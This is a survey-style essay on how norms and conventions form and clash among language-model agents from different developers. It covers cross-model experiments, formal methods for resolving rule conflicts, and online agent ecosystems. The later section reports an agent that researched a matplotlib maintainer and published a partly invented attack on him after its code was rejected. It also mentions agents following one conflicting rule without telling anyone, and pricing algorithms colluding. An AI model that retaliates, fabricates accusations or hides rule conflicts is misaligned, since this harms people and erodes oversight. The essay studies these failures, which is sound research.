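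Spreading the meetings across all the agents brought the biggest improvement, so leaving some out had caused much of the problem. But the last row shows that similarity routing can keep a population divided even when no agent is left out. Once two groups prefer different labels, their members no longer meet, and nothing they see contradicts their habit. This can happen even when every agent uses the same model. Populations made up entirely of Qwen2.5-32B never agreed in 126 runs under similarity routing with memory, but agreed in all 18 runs under each of the other pairing rules.

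When the program deliberately paired agents from different groups, the four-model mixture agreed in 14 of 18 runs with memory. Another mixture, of Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and TinyLlama, stayed divided under random pairing and under two rules that paired disagreeing agents, repeatedly ending with eight agents on one label and two on another. The split followed model families, evidently with the Yi agents on one side.

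Over three runs of each of these pairing rules, Yi agents saw a non-Yi partner use a different label about 1,000 times, and non-Yi agents saw a Yi partner use a different label about as often. Yi agents used their partner's label in the next round in only 1.5 to 3.0 per cent of these cases, and non-Yi agents did so in 0.4 to 5.7 per cent.

Yi agents can coordinate well with one another, so the problem lies in how they respond to what they see. In separate tests, the researchers showed each model three records that all favoured the same label. The Qwen models preferred that label in all 30 tests for each of the two labels. Yi preferred it in only 15 of 30 tests for one label and 22 of 30 for the other.

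The format of the records may have made this worse. Each record includes both the agent's own label and its partner's, so an agent that holds out sees its own label in its history as often as its partners' labels. In Minegishi and colleagues' game, an agent's memory contained only labels it had heard from others, which could be one reason those populations nearly always agreed.

A model's success among its own copies doesn't predict how it will do in a group with other models. A group of larger Qwen models with two TinyLlama agents reached lasting agreement under most pairing rules. When the researchers replaced the TinyLlama agents with two Yi agents, the group agreed only temporarily, if at all.

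### One missed payment

An agent loses nothing by giving up a meaningless label, but in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) mixed models in a game where a mismatch can lose players their units. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what the others contributed. The pool has to reach 120, so a fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If it falls short, the players lose all their remaining units with probability *p*. Reaching the target leaves the group with more units on average than contributing nothing only if *p* is above one half.

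When grouped with copies of themselves, most of the five models each paid about the same amount at every positive level of risk, but the models differed in how much they paid and when. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly 2 per round. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 per round and then nothing in the last round. Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share.

The researchers then mixed every pair of models in groups of six, with one to five agents from the first model and the rest from the second, in 1,500 games. Five Gemini agents with one Qwen3-235B agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas six Gemini agents had always reached it. Suppose *p*, the chance of losing everything if the group misses the target, is 0.9, and everyone pays 2 per round until the Qwen agent skips the last payment. The pool stops at 118 and misses the target. The Qwen agent has 22 units left and the others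 have 20, but the risk of losing them reduces their average value to 2.2 and 2. If the Qwen agent had paid, all six would have kept 20.

Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 agents could accommodate the same partner because they paid more than they needed to. When all members of a group pay exactly their fair share, they waste nothing, but they have no margin for an outsider with a slightly different habit.

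The models responded somewhat to their partners. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units on average, and Gemini and Claude Haiku stopped paying once the pool was full. In games with scripted partners, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid.

But these adjustments were crude. Even when the best response was to contribute nothing, every model contributed at some point in the game. With partners that never contributed, Qwen3-235B put in about 30 units, including 12 after the target had become impossible to reach. Bad arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

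Habits also persisted when *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) put several models in the same network to play social dilemmas. Mistral cooperated in 94 to 100 per cent of its decisions, depending on the shape of the network, while Phi3 cooperated in 28 to 37 per cent.

A habit can prevail even if no model changes its behaviour, because developers or users may replace models that earn less. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. At any table, players that pay less do better than those that pay more, unless everyone loses everything. Copying therefore favours Qwen3-235B if the whole population is a single table. At *p* = 0.9, the tables that result from copying would reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if somebody chose the model at random.

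In a population of 30 that mixes at random, copying favours Gemini at moderate and high risk. Some Gemini agents then end up in groups without a Qwen agent and keep their 20 units, which raises Gemini's average. The change already occurs in a population of seven or eight agents. A developer that compares models only within one small group could therefore pick the model that causes the group to fail.

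### When agents can make agreements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether different rules of interaction can make a mix of models cooperate. They had six models play four social dilemmas in every possible combination and told each model to maximise its own points. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates.

| Rule | How it works | Average score | Score after better-earning models spread |
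|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Partners change, but each can see the other's recent moves | 0.32 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a program decide for them, and they know its plan | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues used a version of the replicator equation that tracks the shares of models instead of labels, with each model's growth depending on its earnings. This process eliminates the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when none of these rules are in place, but it eliminates the models that fail to cooperate when there is repetition, mediation or contracts.

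Nearly all the models defected when no rule was in place, so their cooperation under the other rules wasn't just a fixed habit. They responded less sensibly to a partner's reputation. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Under these conditions, the models would cooperate fairly readily with a newcomer at first, then less often even if it cooperated. Showing the models more of the history, including how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the average score further, to 0.23.

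Mediation and contracts also let a model spread its preferred rule openly. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract, the agents vote, and they play under the winning proposal. A single good proposal often got all the agents to cooperate, even if some of them couldn't have written it.

Agreement didn't guarantee equal gains, though. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes too nice.

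### Outsiders in settled groups

In all these experiments, the different models started together, but even one contrary example can disturb a group that has already settled on a convention. After populations of Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-32B had agreed on a label, Saab and Abdallah inserted a conflicting record into their histories. When it was the newest record, the population lost its agreement in all 18 runs with each model. When it was the oldest, the population lost its agreement in 10 of 18 runs with the 14B model and in none with the 32B model. Every disrupted population later recovered.

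A more persistent outsider can do lasting damage when resources are limited. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everybody took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can safely take 10 tons from a full lake. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

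In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable level. A fifth then joined, with no knowledge of the earlier months and with instructions to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The researchers ran this test five times with the lake and five times in each of two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river:

| Measure | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
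|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Equality of catches (100 means equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The drop in the first row is only three runs, from eight of 15 to five. The fall in equality is larger, which is unsurprising because the newcomer was told to be selfish. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the residents explained their norm. The newcomer also didn't know the norm, and giving it the same instructions as the residents would show how much damage that ignorance does by itself.

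Outsiders can also differ in their underlying model. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that norms in a similar resource game varied more with the choice of model than with whether the agents started out selfish or altruistic. However, each society ran on a single model.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) mixed models in the lake fishing scenario in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Groups of only DeepSeek-V3 agents fish sustainably, while groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents empty the lake in the first month, before they can talk. The second column below assumes that each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek agent takes 10.

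| Group | Safe catch per agent in month 2 (tons) | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 8 | All | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6 | One in three | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 4 | None | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 2 | None | 1.3 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent pointed out that a GPT-4o-mini agent had taken too much. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to take 10 tons in future, but by then even 10 tons each would have been too much. The DeepSeek agents sometimes had to catch less than their normal share to save the lake and maintain their convention. Groups of GPT-4-turbo agents last all 12 months by themselves, but four of them with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average.

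Curvo and colleagues conclude that the stronger models influenced the weaker one. That seems likely, but groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini end too early to show how they would fish after seeing the lake shrink. Adding a warning to the prompt about what happens if everyone overfishes was also enough to make those groups last the full 12 months. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have learned mainly a fact about the lake from the other models, rather than a norm.

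A game in which agents contribute tokens to a group gives clearer evidence of conformity. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself, but when one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5 per cent for 20 rounds. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so Qwen must have responded to the others' behaviour, not their identity. Nobody could enforce contributions in this version. With an elected manager, even a group of Grok and Qwen agents, which both defect by themselves, cooperated 88 per cent of the time, so results with a manager are weaker evidence of peer influence.

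## How are conflicts between written rules detected and resolved?

If both sides write their rules in a form a program can read, the program can look for clashes before any agent acts. Researchers who mix language models, by contrast, usually have to watch them play before they can see that two norms clash.

### What counts as a conflict

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) reviews about thirty proposals for agents with explicit norms. It defines a normative conflict as a situation where complying with one norm violates another. The clearest case is an obligation and a prohibition on the same action, since the agent breaks a rule whatever it does. Two obligations, such as answering the phone immediately and serving customers at the till, can also conflict if the agent can't carry out both at once.

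A permission and a prohibition clash less severely than an obligation and a prohibition, because the agent can avoid any violation by not using the permission. Some researchers reserve "conflict" for an obligation against a prohibition and call the milder case an "inconsistency", while others swap the two terms.

A direct conflict is visible in the rules themselves, such as when one rule requires an action that another forbids the same agent to take. Detecting an indirect conflict also requires some knowledge of the world. For example, a rule that permits agents to move conflicts with a rule that forbids them to fly only where they can't move any other way. Belonging to two groups can also create a conflict. Santos and colleagues describe an example in which one rule forbids Christians to kill and another requires soldiers to kill when ordered to. These rules conflict only for someone who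 is both.

### A robot in a quiet hospital

Suppose a delivery robot's owner obliges it to announce itself aloud on every arrival between 20:00 and 24:00, and a hospital forbids all sound from 22:00 to 06:00. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give a method that can find and remove this conflict while the system is running. Let *T* be the time in hours, counting on past midnight so that 06:00 is 30. The two rules are then:

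- The robot must announce itself at *T*, if 20 ≤ *T* ≤ 24.
- No agent may make a sound at *T*, if 22 ≤ *T* ≤ 30.

The check has four steps:

1. The program looks up how the actions are related. Its designer has told it that announcing oneself counts as making a sound, so the obligation to announce is also an obligation to make a sound. This makes the conflict an indirect one.
2. It tries to match the two rules by unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. Here "any agent" becomes "the robot", and both rules refer to the same *T*. If the hospital's rule had applied only to some other robot, no values would work and there would be no conflict.
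3. It tests whether the conditions of both rules can hold together. They can, for 22 ≤ *T* ≤ 24.
4. It checks that both rules are in force during the same period, for example this year.

The program resolves the conflict by curtailing one of the rules, which means narrowing its scope until the two no longer overlap. For each condition of the other rule, it makes a copy of the curtailed rule and adds the opposite of that condition. If the program curtails the obligation, one copy gets the extra condition *T* < 22 and covers 20:00 to 22:00. The other gets *T* > 30, which can't be true before midnight, so the program discards it. The robot now announces itself until 22:00 and then keeps quiet.

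If the prohibition is narrowed instead, every other agent must still keep quiet all night, but the robot only has to do so after midnight. This exemption is wider than the owner needs, because the program treated the announcement only as a sound, and so the robot could also play music between 22:00 and 24:00. A more careful rule would record the kind of sound.

If the owner wanted only one announcement during the evening, the robot could make it at 21:00 and obey both rules. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that obligations normally have this "at least once" reading, but for simplicity they treat every variable as meaning "for all values". Their method could therefore report a conflict where none exists.

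The system also has to restore a curtailed rule if the rule it conflicted with is removed. When the hospital drops its quiet hours, the robot should go back to announcing itself until midnight. The system therefore keeps a history of its rules. To remove one, it returns to the state before that rule was added and adds all the later rules again.

In a larger example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers by helicopter, but the rules forbid helicopters to fly in bad weather. The commander could ask a partner team with its own helicopters for help, but another rule forbids sharing intelligence. The program can work out an exception to either prohibition, and the people in charge choose between them. It seems right to leave that choice to people, since flying in bad weather would still be dangerous even if an exception removed the conflict.

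### Which rule gives way?

In a shorter version of the survey, Santos and colleagues (2018) find that most proposals rank the conflicting norms. Lawyers have long done this by three principles, which favour the norm from the higher authority, the more recent norm or the more specific norm. Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer write such principles as policies that tell the program which of two norms to curtail. If no policy favours the norm being added, their program curtails it and leaves the older ones unchanged. An earlier version always curtailed prohibitions, to leave agents as much choice as possible.

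Suppose the hospital wrote its rule in 2020 and the owner wrote the robot's rule in 2026. The robot arrives with its owner's rule and then reads the hospital's.

| How the program chooses | Rule that prevails from 22:00 to 24:00 |
|---|---|
| Rank of the issuer | The higher authority's, if both sides accept one ranking |
| Recency, by date of writing | The owner's |
| Recency, by when the robot received the rule | The hospital's |
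| Specificity | Unclear, since the owner's rule covers fewer sounds but neither period contains the other |
| Existing rules stay | The owner's |
| Prohibitions always yield | The owner's |

The method in the fifth row is a poor default for a visiting agent. Every rule the agent encounters in another population is new to it, so its home rules always take precedence.

Recency and specificity can also disagree about plain statements from one person. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe an assistant that has to follow the changing wishes of a woman called Karli about her medical information. Their own method combines the two principles:

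| What Karli says, in order | Question | Recency | Specificity | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share my health conditions with my children. Later: don't share my medical records. | May it tell the children? | No | Yes | No |
| Don't tell my husband about my prescriptions. Later: you may share my medical records. | May it tell the husband about them? | Yes | No | No |

Under their method, a permission overrides a prohibition only if it came later and covers only cases the prohibition also covers. Otherwise the prohibition wins, and if Karli has said nothing, the assistant assumes that it may not share. This is sensible for private information, where silence usually does less harm than disclosure. For acts such as walking or sitting, they suggest assuming permission instead. The method also treats "you must share" as "you may share", so it can stop the assistant from acting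 but never require it to act.

When two rules conflict, the choice of which one to override can affect how much of the overridden rule still applies. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) gives the example of an agent that should work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00. If the lunch rule takes priority, the agent still works for seven hours, but if the work rule takes priority, the agent gets no lunch at all. Giving priority to the more specific rule prevents narrow rules like this one from being overridden entirely.

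### Arguments and colours

A priority rule compares two norms at a time, but a norm can also lose its force because of another fact. Formal argumentation handles this by treating norms and reasons as arguments that attack one another. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of them.

In the hospital, the quiet rule is a reason against announcing. If a patient is about to walk into the robot, that is a reason not to apply the quiet rule, so the obligation to announce applies again. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* builds on a design in which several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, can each contribute such arguments. People often have to write the exceptions by hand, but the thesis also develops an algorithm to extract them.

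Without such a further reason, argumentation doesn't settle the conflict. If the owner's rule and the hospital's rule only attack each other, each defends itself, so either one alone is an admissible set.

Joyce combines argumentation with graph colouring to deal with many norms at once. The program draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that norms of one colour never conflict. It scores each colour, for instance by how often its norms outrank the norms they conflict with, and keeps the norms of the best colour. Designers can base the ranking on authority, recency or specificity. (Joyce's printed formula for recency rewards the earlier norm, so anyone who uses it should reverse it.)

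Joyce proves that the result is always admissible. But the method assumes that all attacks are mutual, which makes every set without internal conflicts admissible. The proof therefore doesn't show that the program kept the right norms.

Because the colouring ignores rank, the program can drop an important duty unnecessarily. Suppose an employee faces two unrelated conflicts. The duty of confidentiality outranks a duty to share information with a partner company, and serving at the till outranks answering the phone. The colouring may put confidentiality with the phone and sharing with the till. Each colour then contains one higher-ranked duty and scores 1, so the program drops the other higher-ranked duty whichever colour it picks. Confidentiality and the till don't conflict, and keeping both would score 2.

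Joyce tested the method on random sets of 16 norms. It kept more norms than random removal did, but fewer than an earlier argumentation method by Oren and colleagues. An improved version restores any dropped norm that doesn't conflict with the kept ones. This version kept more norms but didn't raise the score for keeping higher-ranked ones.

Another version keeps every norm by adding exceptions to the ones that lose a conflict, such as "work, except when the lunch rule applies". In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of norms, counting each exception as one step. Joyce didn't test this version.

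Curtailment, as Vasconcelos and colleagues define it, can greatly increase the number of rules because it splits them into copies. If a new rule has to yield to *n* existing rules with *c* conditions each, it can be split into *c*ⁿ copies. With ten existing rules of three conditions each, that makes 59,049 copies. If the ten existing rules yield to a new rule with three conditions instead, there are at most 30 copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely in practice, and suggest splitting the system into separate activities that each have fewer rules.

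### Conflicts among three rules

Santos and colleagues found that all the detection methods in their 2017 survey could only detect conflicts between two norms. Some conflicts need at least three. Suppose the robot has these rules:

- Its owner obliges it to deliver medicine to a ward between 22:00 and 24:00.
- The hospital forbids sound from 22:00 to 06:00.
- A safety regulation obliges robots to announce themselves aloud whenever they enter a ward.

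The robot can obey any two of these rules, but not all three. It can deliver the medicine silently, announce itself as it delivers, or stay out of the ward. A program that checks only pairs of rules will find no conflict, and Joyce's graph will have no lines between these rules, so the program will keep all of them.

Checking every combination of rules soon becomes impractical as the number of rules grows. Twenty rules form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, and each extra rule roughly doubles the number of combinations. A program can save time by grouping rules that concern the same agent, place and action, and checking combinations only within each group. But grouping by action would miss the conflict in the ward unless the program first worked out how three different actions, delivering, making a sound and announcing, are related.

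Another option is to check first whether any course of action satisfies all the rules, and to look for the conflicting rules only if none does. This can also take very long in the worst case, but it avoids checking combinations of rules one by one when there is no conflict.

### Different words and different authorities

All these checks depend on a shared vocabulary. If the hospital's rule forbids "noise" and the program's data doesn't list an announcement as a kind of noise, unification fails and the program reports no conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such relationships between actions takes careful work in realistic settings. Olson and colleagues assume that their agent already has the background knowledge it needs. When a program finds no conflict between two independently written sets of rules, the reason may therefore be only that they use different words.

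Some checkers use an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain and how they are related. Santos and colleagues describe one in which a rule for an organisation also applies to its departments, the roles in them and the people who hold those roles. It can also record that one action is part of another, or that an agent can't do two things at once. Two institutions with good ontologies could still need someone to translate between them.

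Even if the program finds the conflict, the two sides may not accept the same way of resolving it. Vasconcelos and colleagues rank authorities by role, such as commander, lieutenant and sergeant, in descending order, but a hospital and a robot's owner don't share a chain of command. If the robot ranks rules by the date they were written and the hospital puts its own authority first, each side can remove every conflict from its own copy of the rules. But the robot will still announce itself at 23:00, and the hospital will penalise it.

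*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) argues that, in general, priority rules work only as far as a community has agreed on them and still accepts their results. Developers who train agents on different welfare functions face the same difficulty when they look for a procedure to settle their disagreement. One line of work in the surveys deals with conflicts between institutions by ranking the institutions, but it mostly covers institutions that share governance.

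Detecting a conflict is useful even when there is no agreed rule for which norm takes priority. A robot that finds the conflict before it sets out can ask its owner and the hospital what to do, or decline the delivery.

### Rules in ordinary language

Most institutions write their rules in ordinary language, which a formal checker can't use until the rules are translated. Olson and colleagues built an assistant, SocialBot, that translates short statements such as "Do not share my medical records" into formal norms. They tested it on 1,536 artificial conversations. In each one, a user stated some preferences and two norms that might conflict, and another user then asked about those preferences.

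In one conversation, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the assistant to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits it to share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the assistant should decline, because the permission also covers people other than Socrates and so isn't just an exception to the prohibition.

SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 conversations. This is good evidence that the priority method works as intended, but weaker evidence about translation, because the assistant handles only a restricted range of English and the test involved only one kind of action. SocialBot also follows one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh an owner's rules against a hospital's.

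Language models can read much less structured text. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested whether they notice conflicts within a user's instructions, which need not be obligations or prohibitions. When an instruction contained more than two conflicts, Qwen2.5-32B identified them with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. But models often didn't mention conflicts when they were simply carrying out the instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged them in 32 per cent of cases with one or two conflicts and 64 per cent of cases with five or six. A visiting agent that did the same could notice that two rules clash and follow one without telling either institution. Newer models may do better.

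Legal text is a harder test. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) alters clauses in contracts to test whether models can find the resulting discrepancies, including deadlines that no longer match the law. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were inconsistent in basic steps, such as inferring that an agent is allowed to do what it is required to do. They also had particular trouble with negation, which is a serious weakness in a conflict checker because a prohibition is an obligation not to do something.

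A language model can instead work alongside a formal checker. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), the checker finds conflicts and produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the rules clash. The language model explains the problem in plain words and suggests two fixes, and a person edits the rules and runs the checker again. Finding conflicts therefore doesn't depend on the model, and the checker can catch a suggested fix that leaves the rules in conflict, but it can't catch a mistake in the original translation of the rules. If somebody mistakenly enters the hospital's quiet hours as starting at midnight, the checker will use that time and report that the robot may announce itself at 23:00.

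## What could go wrong when independently developed agents meet?

A delivery robot can read a hospital's rules before it sets out, but agents that meet online often deal with each other without any such check. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) contrasts teams of agents that one company designs and directs with agents that private users launch. The privately launched agents find each other through open registries and have no common supervisor.

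### Where agents meet

Ruan's main example is OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer, with more than two million monthly users. Many OpenClaw agents join Moltbook, a social network for agents, which had about 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of them active during one study. Even that may overstate the number of agents, because a huge amount of the activity clearly came from humans posing as AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

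Agents can also deal with each other directly. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents from different developers find and message one another, and a payment protocol called x402 lets them buy each other's services for small sums. Hammond and colleagues report that groups of agents already trade million-dollar assets. Agents also meet in software projects. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, cite an estimate that in early 2026 close to 30 per cent of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted coding agents, as had 76 per cent of new projects.

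Agents exchange offers, code and money through these channels, but don't learn from them which price a partner considers fair or what behavior the partner's population punishes.

### Which failures a norm clash can cause

Besides miscoordination and conflict, Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a third way for groups of agents to fail. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and the standard example is sellers keeping prices high together.

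Agents that follow different norms can fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model, on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in two of 40. The experiment did not include a pair trained on the same country's rules, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the failures.

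Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or sending messages takes too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict, which more capable agents could make worse. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could have been better for at least one side without being worse for another. This includes retaliation by an agent that believes it is enforcing a fair rule. It also includes the exclusion of an outsider that would have complied, if both sides would have gained from dealing with each other.

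Collusion is different, since sellers with clashing conventions should find it harder to keep prices up together.

Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and weak security. Several of these can turn a small clash of norms into a large one. They warn, for instance, that a negotiating agent trained with too few negotiating styles may become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

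### A negotiation that goes wrong

Suppose a supplier's agent sells a part to a manufacturer's agent every week. The part costs 60 to make, fitting it costs the manufacturer another 20, and the finished machine sells for 120, so each sale creates a gain of 40. The manufacturer's agent learned in a population that splits gains equally. The supplier's agent learned in one that splits them in proportion to what each side spends, here three to one in the supplier's favor.

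| Outcome | Supplier gains | Manufacturer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 80 (equal split) | 20 | 20 |
| Price of 90 (split by spending) | 30 | 10 |
| Price of 95 | 35 | 5 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

The negotiation could then go like this:

1. The supplier's agent asks for 90 and the manufacturer's agent offers 80. Each did well in its own population and expects the other to accept.
2. In training, the manufacturer's agent met prices above the equal split only from cheats. It classifies the 90 as cheating and cancels this week's order, a penalty that worked at home.
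3. The supplier's agent has never seen anyone cancel over a fair price. It classifies the cancellation as an offence and adds its own population's usual surcharge of 5.
4. The manufacturer's agent takes the 95 as confirmation. It cancels two more orders and enters a complaint of overcharging in a record that other buyers read.
5. Other buyers' agents avoid the supplier. Some of them also split gains by spending, and would have paid 90 without complaint.

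The three cancelled orders cost the companies a combined 120, although they disagreed about only 10 per order. Both agents behaved as they had in training, so testing each agent within its own population would not have revealed a problem. By the fifth step, buyers are shunning a supplier that follows their own norm.

More intelligent agents wouldn't necessarily avoid this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that a designer may commit an agent to rejecting unfair offers, or the agent may pick up such a commitment by accident, from training or from imitating people. It adds that one agent may consider its threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff, since agents can reasonably start with different beliefs about such things.

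The process is easiest to stop at the second step, where a language-model agent could ask why the price is 90. The answer helps only if the agent can distinguish a fair rule it doesn't share from an excuse.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The task carried the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The project reserves some easy tasks for newcomers to open source, and it requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

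Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who closed the request, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026). The agent looked up his past work and personal information, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, partly based on invented details. It later apologised and kept offering code to other projects. Shambaugh told the agent that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off on banning it.

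This looks a lot like retaliation by an agent that believes it is in the right. In the post, the agent appeals to a norm of its own, that projects should judge code on its merits whoever wrote it, and calls the refusal discrimination. But the evidence points mainly to poor configuration and supervision, not to a clash of learned norms. The project had published its rules, so the agent didn't have to infer them. Its operator, who came forward anonymously, had told it to find and fix bugs and to handle replies itself. A file describing its personality included the label "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down.

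The operator denies ordering the post or reading it in advance. In a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted by itself, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. A combative personality file would explain the attack in the first case and a human would in the other two, so none of these explanations requires a population of other agents.

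The agent could still have brought a foreign norm to matplotlib. It was able to edit its own file and had spent time on Moltbook, so it might have picked up the lines about not standing down and championing free speech from other agents. The operator doesn't know when those lines appeared or changed, but dated copies of the file could settle the question.

### Rules that differ from project to project

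Open-source projects provide better evidence of conflicting local norms. Of the 281 policies on AI contributions that Hora and colleagues examined, about 83 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 15 per cent forbid it, while nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects want an "Assisted-by" line in the message that accompanies a change. Others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add by default, so an agent that follows the rules in one project can break them in another. NumPy's *AI Policy* doesn't let agents submit code autonomously, and allows people to use AI in their messages only for translation and grammar.

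Of the 188 countermeasures that Hora and colleagues found in the policies, 48 per cent are about closing unwanted requests aggressively and 21 per cent are about banning or blocking users. These figures count what projects say they will do, so they don't measure how often projects punished anyone. People wrote the rules, so the conflict is between an agent's default habits and the norms of human communities, not yet between two populations of agents.

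Several other well-known failures did not involve clashing norms. A security failure at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of its agents' access tokens. Hammond and colleagues describe two older cases in which automated systems may have been too similar or coordinated too well. In 2010, trading algorithms contributed to a crash that cut the value of the US stock market by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. In Germany, petrol stations' pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two sellers, which suggests collusion.

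### Agreements between developers

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers should agree on compatible ways of bargaining before they release their agents. Without such an agreement, the agents could also disagree about the bargaining procedure, just as they could about higher-order norms. Developers know less about who would gain from a given rule, so they can accept one more easily. They also have a strong shared interest in avoiding disaster.

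Developers probably couldn't install a bargaining rule directly in a trained network. They could instead agree on rewards, training environments or limits on what agents may learn, or build one system together.

The Center's own simple model shows how this can fail. If one developer chooses first, the other does best to follow. In a close race, each may commit before seeing the other's choice. If they release new versions repeatedly, either may hold out for several rounds, hoping the other gives in. The rewards described earlier for building an agent that never yields make holding out more tempting.

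The model has only two developers, but far more people's choices now matter. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies and gave it a personality that none of those companies had chosen. An agreement between the companies could still make their models' default behaviour compatible, but it wouldn't bind the operator. The companies also couldn't confirm compliance by reading each other's code. They could exchange frozen agents and test them in cross-play, but each company could then search the others' agents for weaknesses.

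### Identities, records and institutions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools that are external to the agents. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. A certificate contains claims about the agent, such as how much it can do without approval. An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can include both the binding and the certificate. Shambaugh had no way to find the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun. An ID linked to the operator would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to, though it would not have changed the agent's view of the refusal.

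A certificate could also state a norm, for example that an agent splits gains equally. The manufacturer's agent would then have known what to expect. Such a claim is hard to check, because nobody can yet give firm guarantees about how an agent will behave in general. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues recall a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The sites it certified turned out to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

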